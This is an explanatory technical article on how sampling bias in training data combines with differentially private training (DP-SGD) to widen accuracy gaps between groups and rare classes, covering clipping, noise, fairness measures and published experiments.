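# How sampling bias in training data widens group disparities under differential privacy

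## Private training and where sampling bias enters

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much the result of a computation, such as a published statistic or a trained machine-learning model, can depend on any one person's record. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined it in 2006, and the US Census Bureau, Google and Apple have since used it. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide for people who train models, describes it as a de facto standard for reasoning about information leakage. Machine learning needs such a standard because a trained model can reveal its training data. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) cites an attack that recovered images from a facial recognition system.

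Differentially private training reduces accuracy, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* that the losses are largest for classes and groups with few examples. These uneven losses depend heavily on the training sample. Sampling bias is a systematic difference between that sample and the population the model will serve. It can hurt a group in any model, and hurt it further when training is private. This additional harm comes from how private training works, so this section explains that first.

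### What the guarantee requires

Imagine running the same analysis twice, once on a dataset that contains a certain person's record and once on the same dataset without it. DP requires every possible outcome to be about as likely in one run as in the other. Formally, a randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set of outputs S,

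Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) and delta (δ) make up the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. When δ is zero and ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7, so an outcome with a 1% chance when the person is absent can have at most a 2.7% chance when the person is present. The inequality also holds with the datasets swapped, so the chance must be at least about 0.37%. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, which is hardly a formal limit. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, report a consensus that ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, while many real deployments have used values up to 20. Theirs was a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which published the final version in March 2025. Delta allows a small exception to the limit set by ε. It has to be well below one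 divided by the number of records, because at around that size a procedure could publish a few people's complete records and still satisfy the definition.

The guarantee covers whatever counts as one record. In the experiments of Abadi and colleagues, a record was one image with its label, so a person who contributed ten images would have a weaker guarantee than the stated ε. When δ is zero, the bound for k records together is e^(kε).

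By the last formula, removing all five members of a group at ε = 0.1 changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.65. The trained model comes out much the same with or without the group's data, so it can learn little that is specific to them. For a group of 1,000, the bound is e^100, which is too large to be a useful limit. DP hides very small groups as a side effect of hiding individuals, and its definition does not address how accurate the result is for anyone.

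### Sensitivity

The amount of noise a procedure needs depends on its sensitivity, the most that one record can change its result. A count has sensitivity 1, since one person adds at most one to it. To make the count private, an analyst adds random noise in proportion to the sensitivity divided by ε. If the noise follows a Laplace distribution, a common choice for single numbers, and ε = 1, the error is under 3 about 95% of the time.

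The noise has the same scale whether the true count is 20 or 20 million, so it does more harm to the accuracy of small counts. An error of 3 is 15% of a count of 20 but trivial for a count of 20 million. Near and Darais show this with population counts by race in one Massachusetts census district. At ε = 1, the error bar for the smallest group, American Indians, was larger than the group itself, while the error bars for the largest groups were tiny relative to their populations.

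### DP-SGD, step by step

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averages the gradients of a small random batch of examples, moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction, and repeats this thousands of times.

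DP-SGD, the standard private version, comes from Abadi and colleagues. Each training step runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch. Each of the N training examples enters with probability q = L/N, so the batch holds L examples on average.
2. Compute a separate gradient for every example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds the clipping bound C, scale it down to length C, and otherwise leave it alone.
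4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC to every entry of the sum, where z is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by L to get an average.
7. Move the parameters against this noisy average, by an amount that the learning rate sets.

Clipping replaces a gradient g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is its length. For a model with two parameters and C = 1, clipping shortens the gradient (3, 4) from length 5 to length 1, giving (0.6, 0.8). The gradient (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. The first gradient is ten times as long as the second before clipping and twice as long afterwards. Examples that the model handles badly tend to have long gradients, so clipping reduces their influence the most, even though the model has the most to learn from them.

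Clipping ensures that adding or removing an example changes the sum by at most C, so C is the sum's sensitivity and the noise can scale with it. Without this bound, one unusual example could change the sum by any amount, and no finite noise would hide it. *Lap2* (2026) explains that DP-SGD does its privacy accounting as if C were 1 and multiplies the noise by C afterwards, so the choice of C does not affect the privacy budget. It does affect accuracy, because a lower bound clips more gradients and a higher one adds more noise.

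The budget depends instead on z, the sampling rate q, the number of steps and δ. Each step uses some of it, and a procedure called the privacy accountant adds up the total. For a run with batches of 1% of the data, z = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues calculated an ε of about 1.26. The best earlier accounting method gave 9.34 for the same run, so their accountant did much to make private deep learning practical.

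The noise added at each step can be larger than the sum of the gradients. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a small network of 431,000 parameters to read handwritten digits, with batches of 256, C = 1 and z = 0.8. The sum of 256 clipped gradients can be at most 256 long, while the noise vector, with 431,000 independent entries of standard deviation 0.8, is about 525 long. Training still works because the noise points in a new random direction at every step and largely cancels over thousands of steps, while the gradients from a pattern that many examples share keep adding up in the same direction. A pattern that appears in only a handful of examples adds little to the sum, and the noise can overwhelm it. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, lists the clipping bound, noise multiplier, learning rate and batch size among the settings that most affect accuracy, so two experiments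 on the same data can find different losses in accuracy.

### Classes and groups

A class is a label that the model predicts. A group is a set of people or examples that share an attribute, such as sex or dialect, across which one compares the model's performance. Fioretto, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks*, write each data point as features x, a group attribute a and a label y. The model has to predict y but may never receive a.

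The same attribute can be the class in one task and a group in another. In a program that guesses sex from a photograph, sex is the class, and skin colour might be the group. In a smile detector, the classes are "smiling" and "not smiling", and sex is a group.

A sample can also be balanced by class but badly unbalanced by group. For a test of sentiment analysis, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov took 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English, and split each set equally between positive and negative. In their digit experiment, they cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500, which unbalanced the classes and involved no groups of people. Results on rare classes are often used to support claims about rare groups. That needs an argument, because the two pose different problems for a model. The digit model has too few examples of one of its answers,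 while the sentiment model has plenty of examples of both answers but too few written in African-American English.

### Two meanings of sampling

"Sampling" refers to two steps here. Sampling bias arises in the first, when someone draws a dataset from a population, for example by collecting photographs, scraping tweets or gathering hospital records. In the second, the training algorithm draws batches from that dataset.

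The second draw, from dataset to batch, preserves the sampling bias on average because DP-SGD gives every record the same chance of entering a batch. In a batch of 256 drawn from the tweets above, about four would be in African-American English. Filling half of each batch from each dialect would correct this imbalance, but it would raise each African-American English tweet's chance of entering a given batch from about 0.4% to 12.8%. Privacy loss grows with the sampling rate, as *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (2025) notes in adapting the guarantee to balanced batches. The smaller group's records would therefore need more noise for the same protection.

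### From population to private model

Yao and Juarez (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 20 studies on why private learning is unfair, arrange the suspected causes in four layers. The lowest is the underlying distribution, meaning the population itself, and the second is the training dataset drawn from it. The third is the learning algorithm with its settings, which engineers choose to suit the dataset, and the top layer is the DP technique, which they choose to suit both. The DP technique directly causes any added harm, since without its noise there would be no private model to compare. But problems in a lower layer affect the layers above it, and Yao and Juarez conclude that the two lowest layers contribute more to the unfairness than researchers have usually recognized.

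They put group imbalance in the population layer because earlier work had studied it only there, but this placement is debatable. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov deleted nine tenths of the 8s, they changed the sample but not the population of handwritten digits. It seems cleaner to treat a group's share of the sample and its share of the population as separate properties, and to define sampling bias as the difference between them. The distinction also matters in practice, because money and effort can often improve a sample but nobody can change the population.

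Suppose group B makes up 20% of the patients a hospital will serve but only 2% of its 50,000 training records, or 1,000 people. A batch of 250 then contains about five records from group B, compared with fifty in a representative sample. With a noise multiplier of 1, the noise along any one direction in parameter space has standard deviation C, the clipping norm. Group B's five clipped gradients can contribute at most 5C along that direction, and only if they all point the same way. In the representative sample, they could contribute up to 50C. The biased sample therefore cuts the group's maximum contribution to a tenth while the noise stays the same.

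This sample would also make a model trained without privacy less accurate for group B. The sample contains less of the variety within group B, and the average loss would give the group's errors a tenth of the weight they would have in a representative sample. But as the model fits the majority's examples, their gradients shrink, while group B's gradients stay large and make up more of each update, which helps the model reduce its errors on group B. Private training weakens this correction because clipping caps the large gradients and the noise does not shrink as the remaining errors do. Longer training also helps less, because each extra step uses some of the privacy budget.

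The gap between two groups in a private model can have three parts. One part may exist even with a perfect sample, because one group's cases are harder to predict. Another comes from flaws in the sample and would appear in any model. Privacy adds the rest. This last part can be large even when the data are balanced, and Fioretto and colleagues warn that people often wrongly attribute all of it to unbalanced data. More recent work still counts the data among the causes. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), a theoretical analysis, traces the uneven harm to differences in feature size, data imbalance, and gradient clipping, of which only clipping is part of the algorithm. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) likewise identifies both minority groups and groups that are easily confused with others as likely to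 be harmed.

### How a sample can mislead

The data in the hospital case has too few examples of one group, which is the sampling flaw researchers have studied most. It causes harm even without privacy, and private training adds to that harm in the way just described.

A sample can also hold enough people from a group but the wrong mix of labels among them. Suppose the hospital saw group B mostly by referral, so that 960 of those 1,000 records come from people who are ill. Any model trained on them will tend to overdiagnose group B. A private model will do the same, because its noise is centered on the estimate from the sample rather than on the true value. Privacy also makes it harder to learn from the 40 healthy members of group B left in the data. At the same sampling rate, one of them appears in about one of every five batches, so the model has almost no chance to learn to recognize them.

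Errors in the data may be more common in one group. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov labelled their tweets as positive or negative with a rule based on emojis and special symbols. If speakers of the two dialects use emojis differently, this rule will mislabel one dialect more often, and even a non-private model will learn the errors. The added effect of privacy is less certain. In a simple two-class case, a wrong label pushes the parameters roughly the opposite way from a right one, so if one in five labels is wrong, five examples give a net push of three instead of five, while the privacy noise stays the same. This is a theoretical argument, and Yao and Juarez found only one study that pointed to data quality as a factor, with no experiment to support it.

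The last flaw is too few examples in total. A small random sample does not favor any group, so this is not strictly sampling bias, but it makes every other flaw worse. A non-private model trained on little data overfits, meaning that it learns quirks of the sample that do not hold elsewhere. Private training has the further problem that one person can move an average of N clipped gradients by roughly C/N, so a smaller N requires more noise in the average. The hospital can reduce this noise by collecting more data. If it collects 500,000 records with the same bias and keeps the sampling rate, noise multiplier and number of steps unchanged, its privacy budget does not change. Each batch now holds 2,500 records. Group B is still only 2% of the data, but it supplies about fifty records per batch, as many as it would have in the small representative sample.

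## Measuring whether privacy widened a gap

To find out whether private training harmed group B more than group A, the hospital needs a non-private model for comparison and a measure of how well each model serves each group. Researchers have used many measures and several kinds of comparison, and the same two models can look fair under one measure or comparison and unfair under another.

### The measures

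Most measures of group fairness share one form, which Yao and Juarez write as M(h; A) − M(h; B), where h is a model and M is a score for its performance on one group. For a model that labels people positive or negative, the true positive rate is the share of truly positive people it labels positive, and the false positive rate is the share of truly negative people it labels positive. The table gives the common measures and the result of each for a useless model that makes the same prediction for everyone.

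| Measure | What it compares | Result for a model with one fixed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy parity | Share of correct predictions in each group | A gap equal to the difference in how common the predicted class is |
| Demographic parity | Share of each group that the model labels positive | Zero gap |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate in each group | Zero gap |
| Equalized odds | True and false positive rates in each group | Zero gap |
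| Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy in the group where it is lowest | Share of the predicted class in the group where it is rarest |
| Excess risk gap | Rise in loss under privacy, for one group and for everyone | No fixed value |

Equalized odds involves two gaps, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates, and papers combine them differently. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) uses the larger gap, while *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) uses the average. If privacy moves the true positive gap from 20 points to 22 and the false positive gap from 10 to 6, the larger gap rises from 20 to 22, but the average falls from 15 to 14.

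The excess risk gap comes from Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*. For group a, the excess risk is

R_a = E[L(θ̃; D_a)] − L(θ*; D_a)

where L is the average loss on the group's data D_a, θ* is the set of parameters that non-private training finds, and θ̃ is the private set. The E means an average over the random noise. The excess risk gap is then ξ_a = |R_a − R|, where R is the excess risk for the whole dataset. Loss is easier to analyse mathematically than accuracy, so theoretical work tends to use it. But loss can rise without changing any prediction, because the model may only have become less confident in answers it still gets right.

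R is an average over the sample, so the gap ξ depends on who is in the sample. Suppose privacy raises the loss by 0.05 for group A and 0.30 for group B. If group B is 2% of the data, R is 0.055 and group B's gap is 0.245. At 20%, R is 0.10 and the gap is 0.20. The harm to each group is the same in both cases, so comparing R_A and R_B directly is safer.

### The gap in one model and the added gap

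Except for excess risk, all these measures describe a single model. If a private model is 10 points less accurate for group B than for group A, that alone does not show whether privacy widened the gap. The added gap is the gap in the private model minus the gap in the non-private one.

The change in the gap also equals group B's drop in accuracy under privacy minus group A's. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) calculates each group's drop as its accuracy in the non-private model minus its average accuracy in the private one. It then takes the absolute value of the difference between two groups' drops, so the result doesn't show whether the gap widened or narrowed. If group A starts 10 points ahead and loses 6 while group B loses 2, the gap narrows to 6 points. If A instead loses 2 and B loses 6, the gap widens to 14. The absolute difference is 4 in both cases.

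A signed gap can be stated as a difference or as a ratio. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 90% for group A and from 90% to 80% for group B. The accuracy gap doubles from 5 points to 10, but group B's error rate is still twice group A's. The difference and the ratio can also move in opposite directions. If accuracy falls from 99% to 95% for group A and from 95% to 90% for group B, the gap grows from 4 points to 5 while the ratio of error rates drops from 5 to 2. The difference seems the better guide to harm because it reflects how many people are affected. In the first example, privacy causes 50 extra errors per 1,000 people in group A and 100 in group B, yet the ratio does not change.

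### When the measure decides the answer

As the table shows, a model that has learned nothing satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds perfectly. This matters for private training because heavy noise can push a model towards a single prediction.

Demelius and colleagues trained models on Adult, a dataset of US census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and compared the results for men and women. The non-private model predicted a high income 18 percentage points more often for men than for women, and its equalized odds gap was 7.6 points. With the worst clipping bound they tried, the private models predicted a low income for everyone, so both gaps were zero. But these models were 19 points more accurate for women than for men, because 88% of the women and 69% of the men in the dataset earn $50,000 or less. The accuracy gap in their most accurate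 non-private model was about 11 points.

A less extreme case comes from Compas, a dataset of criminal defendants on which the model predicts re-arrest. Private training widened the accuracy gap between men and women from 4.9 points to 11.5, but it narrowed the demographic parity gap, the difference in their predicted re-arrest rates, from 26 points to 5. A demographic parity gap that shrinks along with overall accuracy is weak evidence of fairness. Here accuracy fell from 65% to 55%, and some of the private models never predicted a re-arrest.

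Demographic parity and equal opportunity also assume that one outcome is the desirable one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that this makes no sense for tasks like guessing someone's sex from a photograph, and they use accuracy parity instead.

Measures of plain performance, such as accuracy and AUC, can also disagree about whether privacy widened a gap. AUC is the probability that the model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. On Adult, with a well-chosen clipping bound, privacy significantly widened the accuracy gap, though only from 11.3 points to 12.0, and did not widen the AUC gap. On an employment dataset, it widened the AUC gap but not the accuracy gap. Demelius and colleagues made about 65 comparisons of group gaps and found that privacy significantly widened the gap in about 30. They used a 5% threshold without correcting for the number of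 tests, so chance alone would produce about three such results. Most of the 30 are probably real, but a single small one might be due to chance.

### Training data, test data and shared bias

The difference between a group's training accuracy and its test accuracy shows how much the model overfits to that group. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, trained models on photographs of celebrities in which the worst-served group was blond men. Without privacy, accuracy for this group was far higher on the training images than on the test images. With DP-SGD, the difference was small, and it shrank further as the privacy budget got tighter.

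They also prove that DP limits this difference. For an average score between 0 and 1, the expected difference between its values on training and test data is at most (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1). With a negligible δ, this limit is 5 points at ε = 0.1, 46 points at ε = 1 and more than 99 points at ε = 8. The theorem therefore rules out almost no difference at the budgets most people use, and the evidence that private models generalise evenly comes from the experiments.

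This affects where one should measure the added gap. Suppose a non-private model is 99% accurate for both groups on its training data, but 92% accurate for group A and 84% for group B on test data. A private model is 90% accurate for group A and 80% for group B on both kinds of data. Privacy then adds 10 points to the gap on the training data but 2 points on the test data. Most of the 10 points comes from losing memorisation that would never have helped a new patient. Tran and colleagues define excess risk on the training data, so it can also include this loss of memorisation.

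Test data are useful for measuring the gap only if they represent the people the model will serve. They are usually a random part of the dataset, so they have the same sampling bias as the rest. The proof by Kulynych and colleagues doesn't solve this problem, because it covers only test data from the same distribution as the training sample.

A test set that underrepresents a group can understate how much privacy lowers overall accuracy. Suppose privacy lowers accuracy from 92% to 90% for the hospital's group A and from 85% to 70% for group B. In a test set where group B is 2%, as in the hospital's records, overall accuracy falls by 2.3 points. In the actual patient population, where group B is 20%, it falls by 4.6 points.

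Reporting each group separately fixes that, but it can't fix a sample with the wrong mix of labels. In the version of the hospital example where group B came mostly by referral, 960 of its 1,000 records belong to people who are ill. If the hospital keeps a fifth of the records for testing, it has 192 ill and 8 healthy members of group B. A private model that diagnoses everyone in group B as ill will score 96% for that group. If a tenth of group B is ill in the population, the model's real accuracy for the group is 10%. The true and false positive rates are more robust to the mix of labels, since each is calculated from people with the same true label. Here the false positive rate would be 100%, which reveals the problem, though for a less extreme model an estimate from 8 people would be too imprecise to be of much use.

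Labels are sometimes missing for some people. For example, a lender finds out whether its customers repay, but never learns whether the people it rejected would have. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) separates the observed disparity from the true one in such cases. It guarantees that the true disparity is small only if the observed disparity is small and the errors from the missing labels are limited.

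### Small test groups

A test set can contain few examples from a minority group. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment on guessing sex from faces, the training set had 30,000 images, of which 500 showed darker-skinned people. The test set had 5,000 images in the same proportions, so only about 83 showed darker-skinned people.

If a model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its measured accuracy on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 80% and the 83 darker-skinned faces, this is 4.4 points, so the measured accuracy could easily be anywhere from 71% to 89%. For the roughly 4,900 lighter-skinned faces, the standard error is 0.6 points. Reducing it to 1 point for the darker-skinned group would take 1,600 images of that group. A test set with the same proportions would need 96,000 images to include that many, so it is much easier to collect extra test images from the small group.

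Testing both models on the same images makes it easier to tell a real drop in accuracy from luck. If the non-private model gets 66 of the 83 faces right and the private one gets 58, accuracy drops by 9.6 points. If the models had been tested on different faces, the standard error of the drop would be about 6.7 points, and the drop could well be luck. If the faces are the same, and the private model gets 10 wrong that the other got right and 2 right that the other got wrong, the standard error is about 4.0 points, and the drop is 2.4 times as large. Researchers who publish only each group's accuracy leave out the counts needed for this calculation.

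Another problem with worst-group accuracy is that it is the lowest of several noisy measurements. In a second experiment on faces, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared 72 combinations of age, sex and skin colour. If all 72 groups had a true accuracy of 80% and 83 test images each, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be around 70%. The worst group can also differ between the private and non-private models, in which case the change in worst-group accuracy isn't the change for any one group.

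### Repeated runs and the choice of baseline

Private training is random, so two runs on the same data with the same settings give different models. Excess risk is defined as an average over this randomness, and Tran and colleagues estimate it from 100 runs. Demelius and colleagues use five runs, and Suleymanov and colleagues use 20.

More runs don't make up for a small test set. If group B's accuracy varies by 3 points from run to run, the average of 20 runs has a standard error of about 0.7 points from that variation. But if every run is tested on the same 83 images, most of the 4.4 points of uncertainty from the images remains. Suleymanov and colleagues take narrow error bars over 20 runs as a sign that their findings for small groups are stable. Those error bars include the uncertainty from the test data only if each run also draws a new test set.

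Repeating training runs is easy in research on public datasets, where nobody's privacy is really at stake. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov leave repeated runs out of their reported ε. A hospital using real records would use up more of its privacy budget with every extra private model it released or published figures about.

Averaging the model's parameters over many training steps is a less compute-intensive way to reduce randomness. A small group's accuracy can depend on the step at which training stops, and averaging reduces this dependence. It doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because the privacy accounting already covers every intermediate model. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) use parameter averaging to make private models more accurate in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*.

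Researchers also compare private models with non-private models of similar overall accuracy, because less accurate models often have larger gaps anyway. Suppose the hospital's private model is 85% accurate with a gap of 12 points, and its best non-private model is 92% accurate with a gap of 6. Privacy has added 6 points. But a smaller non-private model that is also 85% accurate might have a gap of 11, and against that baseline privacy has added only 1 point. The 6-point increase matters to the hospital's patients, who would otherwise have had the better model. Researchers can use the 1-point increase to estimate how much of the harm is specific to clipping and noise, rather than a result of any loss of accuracy.

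The baseline also depends on the training settings. An experimenter can reuse the non-private model's learning rate and batch size for the private model, or search for better ones. Berrada and colleagues devote much of their work to choosing such settings, and Demelius and colleagues measure the gaps under both approaches.

### Gaps in privacy risk

Groups can also differ in how much privacy they get. Everyone in the dataset has the same ε, but ε is an upper limit on what a model reveals, and the actual amount can be lower for some groups than for others. Researchers estimate this amount with membership inference attacks, which use a model's outputs to guess whether a particular person was in the training data.

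Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, define a person's risk as 2 × (attack accuracy) − 1, so that random guessing scores zero. They average this risk within each group and subtract the lowest group average from the highest. Suleymanov and colleagues average the attack's success rates on members and non-members, without rescaling, so a gap of 5 points on their scale would be 10 points on the first scale.

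Whether DP-SGD narrows the risk gap depends on the attack. Yang and colleagues compared the ten digits in a model that reads handwriting. With one decision threshold for all examples, the gap was 2.45 points without DP-SGD and 2.63 with it. With a threshold for each digit, it was 1.25 in both cases. With a threshold for each example, which makes a stronger attack, it fell from 4.92 to 3.54. They take the first two results as a sign that weaker attacks can lead to the wrong conclusion. But the gap barely changed in either case, so "no clear change" would be a fairer reading.

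The accuracy gap and the risk gap can move in opposite directions. A non-private model may memorise the few examples it has from group B, which exposes those people without improving its predictions for others in the group. Private training prevents this memorisation, but the noise can also hide the patterns that group B's examples share. Group B then has lower privacy risk but worse predictions. Suleymanov and colleagues found that DP reliably reduced the risk, while accuracy for some underrepresented groups fell almost to chance.

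In *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, Naidu (2026) tries to combine the two kinds of gap in one number. Naidu divides the share of a group that the model labels positive by the group's training accuracy minus its test accuracy. That difference limits how well a simple membership attack can do. On the Adult dataset, with groups defined by race, the demographic parity gap was smallest at ε = 5 and ε = 10, but the gap in Naidu's ratio was smallest without differential privacy.

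The ratio is unstable because its denominator is very small. If the model labels 20% of each group positive, and training and test accuracy differ by 0.5 points for one group and 1 point for the other, the ratios are 40 and 20. With 83 test images, a half-point difference is about a ninth of the standard error. Naidu uses 50 runs and sets a minimum for the denominator, and reports that this minimum determines the result at ε = 0.1.

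## Classes with few examples

The simplest way to see what private training does to a rare class is to make a class rare on purpose, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did with MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They kept only 500 images of the digit 8, against about 6,000 of each other digit. The test set still had about 1,000 images of each digit, so 8s made up 0.9% of the training data and roughly a tenth of the test data, which is a plain case of sampling bias. With about 1,000 test images per digit, an accuracy of 77% on one digit has a standard error of only 1.3 points.

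The experiment used the digit 8 because a non-private model misses it more often than any other digit and can mistake it for a 3 or a 9. The comparison digit was 2, which the model rarely mixes up with 8. Training ran for 60 epochs, or passes through the training data, with batches of 256, C = 1 and z = 0.8, which gave ε = 6.23. Without privacy, the model read 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s correctly. With privacy, those figures fell to 77% and 98%, so the gap between the two digits grew by 19 percentage points, from 2 to 21.

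### The arithmetic of one batch

A batch of 256 from this training set contains on average 2.3 images of the digit 8 and 28 of the digit 2. About one batch in ten contains no 8s. With C = 1, the 8s in an average batch can therefore add at most 2.3 to the summed gradient in any one direction and the 2s at most 28, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8.

At those maximums, even the 8s' contribution would be about three times the noise. Real contributions are much smaller, because different images of a digit pull the parameters in different directions. If only a twentieth of each clipped gradient lies along a direction that all images of the digit share, the 8s add 0.12 per step, which is far below the noise, and the 2s add 1.4. Over many steps, the shared part grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the noise grows only with its square root. After one epoch, about 213 steps,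 the 8s have added 25 and the 2s 298, against noise of about 12.

If the gradients keep their length and direction, the number of steps a class needs to reach a given signal-to-noise ratio rises with the square of its rarity. A class with a twelfth as many images as another needs about 140 times as many steps, and the full 60-epoch run had only about 12,800 steps.

### Clipping and noise, alone and together

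Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also trained the model with clipping only and with noise only, and tracked the length of the average gradient for each digit.

| Training | Gradient length for the digit 8 | Accuracy on 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12 at first, below 1 after 10 epochs | 97% |
| Clipping only | 116 at first, below 20 after 50 epochs | 93% |
| Noise only | High at first, then falls quickly | 93% |
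| Both | Reaches 170, still 110 after 60 epochs | 77% |

Clipping or noise alone lowers accuracy by 4 points, and the two together lower it by 20. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conjecture that noise alone does little damage because the unclipped gradients of the 8s have norms over 20, large enough to compensate for it. Clipping alone leaves the 8s with small updates, but these can still change parts of the network that the other digits do not affect. *Author Response for Submission 8969*, their reply to the paper's reviewers, compares clipping alone to a lower learning rate, with which the model reaches the same result more slowly, and says that adding noise prevents it from reaching that result. When both are present, the 8s have only short gradients to overcome the noise.

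The gradient lengths also show how much influence the rare class loses to clipping. Late in private training, the average gradient was about 110 long for the 8s and 11 for the well-represented digits. Without clipping, the gradients of the 2.3 images of 8 in a batch would have a combined length of about 260, compared with about 310 for the 28 images of 2, so the large errors on the 8s would almost make up for their small number. Clipping cuts every one of these gradients to length 1, which leaves the 8s with a twelfth of the influence of the 2s.

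### Larger batches, longer training and fewer images

Larger batches narrowed the gap but also raised ε. A batch of 512 holds an average of 4.7 images of the digit 8, and training adds the same amount of noise to the gradient sum as with a smaller batch, so each step has a clearer signal.

Longer training did not close the gap. The private model's accuracy levelled off below the non-private model's, although the square-root argument above implies steady improvement. That argument does not account for the effect of accumulated noise on the rest of the network. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that the noise keeps the parameters from settling into the finer minima of the loss. They also varied the noise multiplier, using the best clipping bound for each value. The gap was at least 20 points in every private model and under 3 points without privacy.

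With only 50 images of the digit 8, the private model could not learn to recognize it at any ε below 10. Only about one batch in five contained an 8.

### A replication with a much larger loss

Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, repeated the experiment and got a far worse result. Private training lowered accuracy on the 8s by 68 points, from 93% to 25%, and on the 2s by 7 points. The average loss on the 8s at the end of private training was 2.16, close to the 2.30 of a model that gives every digit a probability of one in ten, so the model had learned almost nothing about 8s.

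They used the same 500 images, batch size, number of epochs, clipping bound and noise multiplier, and a network of the same size. Their ε was 6.55 instead of 6.23, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov calculated the 6.23 as if the dataset still had 60,000 images, and they note that this understates the privacy loss. The learning rate was the setting that differed, at 0.01 instead of 0.05.

When clipping shortens nearly every gradient, multiplying the clipping bound C by five makes both the clipped gradients and the noise five times larger. Under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by five. Xu and colleagues happened to test a fivefold increase when they tried clipping bounds from 1 to 5 at their low learning rate.

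| Run | Learning rate | C | Non-private accuracy on 8 | Private accuracy on 8 | Private accuracy on 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | 0.05 | 1 | 97% | 77% | 98% |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.01 | 1 | 93% | 25% | 92% |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.01 | 5 | 93% | 82% | 98% |

With C = 5, the replication comes close to the original, so the small steps probably explain most of the difference. Xu and colleagues' private model had not finished learning, and rare classes are among the last things a model learns. This casts doubt on the claim in the reply to reviewers that changing the learning rate affects accuracy but not fairness.

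In the replication's control, which used the full dataset and the same settings, the 8s lost 7.2 points to privacy and the 2s lost 8.5. The 8s are therefore no more vulnerable than the 2s when both are common, and removing images of 8s made their loss more than nine times as large. Raising C reduced the harm, but at C = 5 the 8s still lost 11 points, compared with 1.5 for the 2s.

### Species, and a small class that did well

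Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested classes that were rare to begin with. They trained a network to identify the broad group of each plant or animal in 60,000 photographs from iNaturalist. They dropped the rarest groups, which left eight, ranging from birds, with 20,574 images, to ray-finned fishes, with 1,119. The network had 27 million parameters, and they had already trained it on ImageNet, a large public image collection.

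Memory limits restricted batches to 32 examples, which on average included about eleven birds and 0.6 fish. With a noise multiplier of 0.6, the noise vector had a length of about 3,100, while the sum of the clipped gradients could have a length of at most 32. At ε = 4.67, the private model nearly matched the non-private one on the large classes but did significantly worse on the smaller ones.

Reptiles were an exception, because both models classified them well despite having relatively few images. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conclude that the accuracy loss does not depend only on class size. One likely reason is that reptiles were easy for this network, perhaps because ImageNet contains many snakes, lizards and turtles. A class whose examples already produce small errors needs little improvement from the private updates. One class out of eight, in one full training run, is weak evidence about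 the cause. It does suggest that the digit experiment overstates the typical harm, because the 8 was both rare and the hardest digit to recognise.

### Why the common class wins

Class imbalance has a second effect, which does not depend on how hard the rare class is to recognise. Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues (2024) give the example of spam, which made up 3% of Twitter posts in 2009, in *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance*. A model that labels every post "not spam" is 97% accurate but catches no spam. They measure imbalance with the imbalance ratio, the number of common examples divided by the number of rare ones, which is about 32 here and about 12 in the digit experiment.

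Training leads towards a model that gives every post the same low chance of being spam, because this is the easiest way to reduce the loss. A model that gives every post a 50% chance has an average loss of 0.69. Giving every post a 3% chance reduces the loss to 0.13 without using any of the words in the posts. To reduce it further, the model has to learn what spam looks like from the few examples it has.

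With differential privacy, a model can easily learn that spam is rare, because nearly every example in the batch teaches this and the signal survives the noise. It has difficulty learning what spam contains, because only about 8 posts in a batch of 256 can teach it that.

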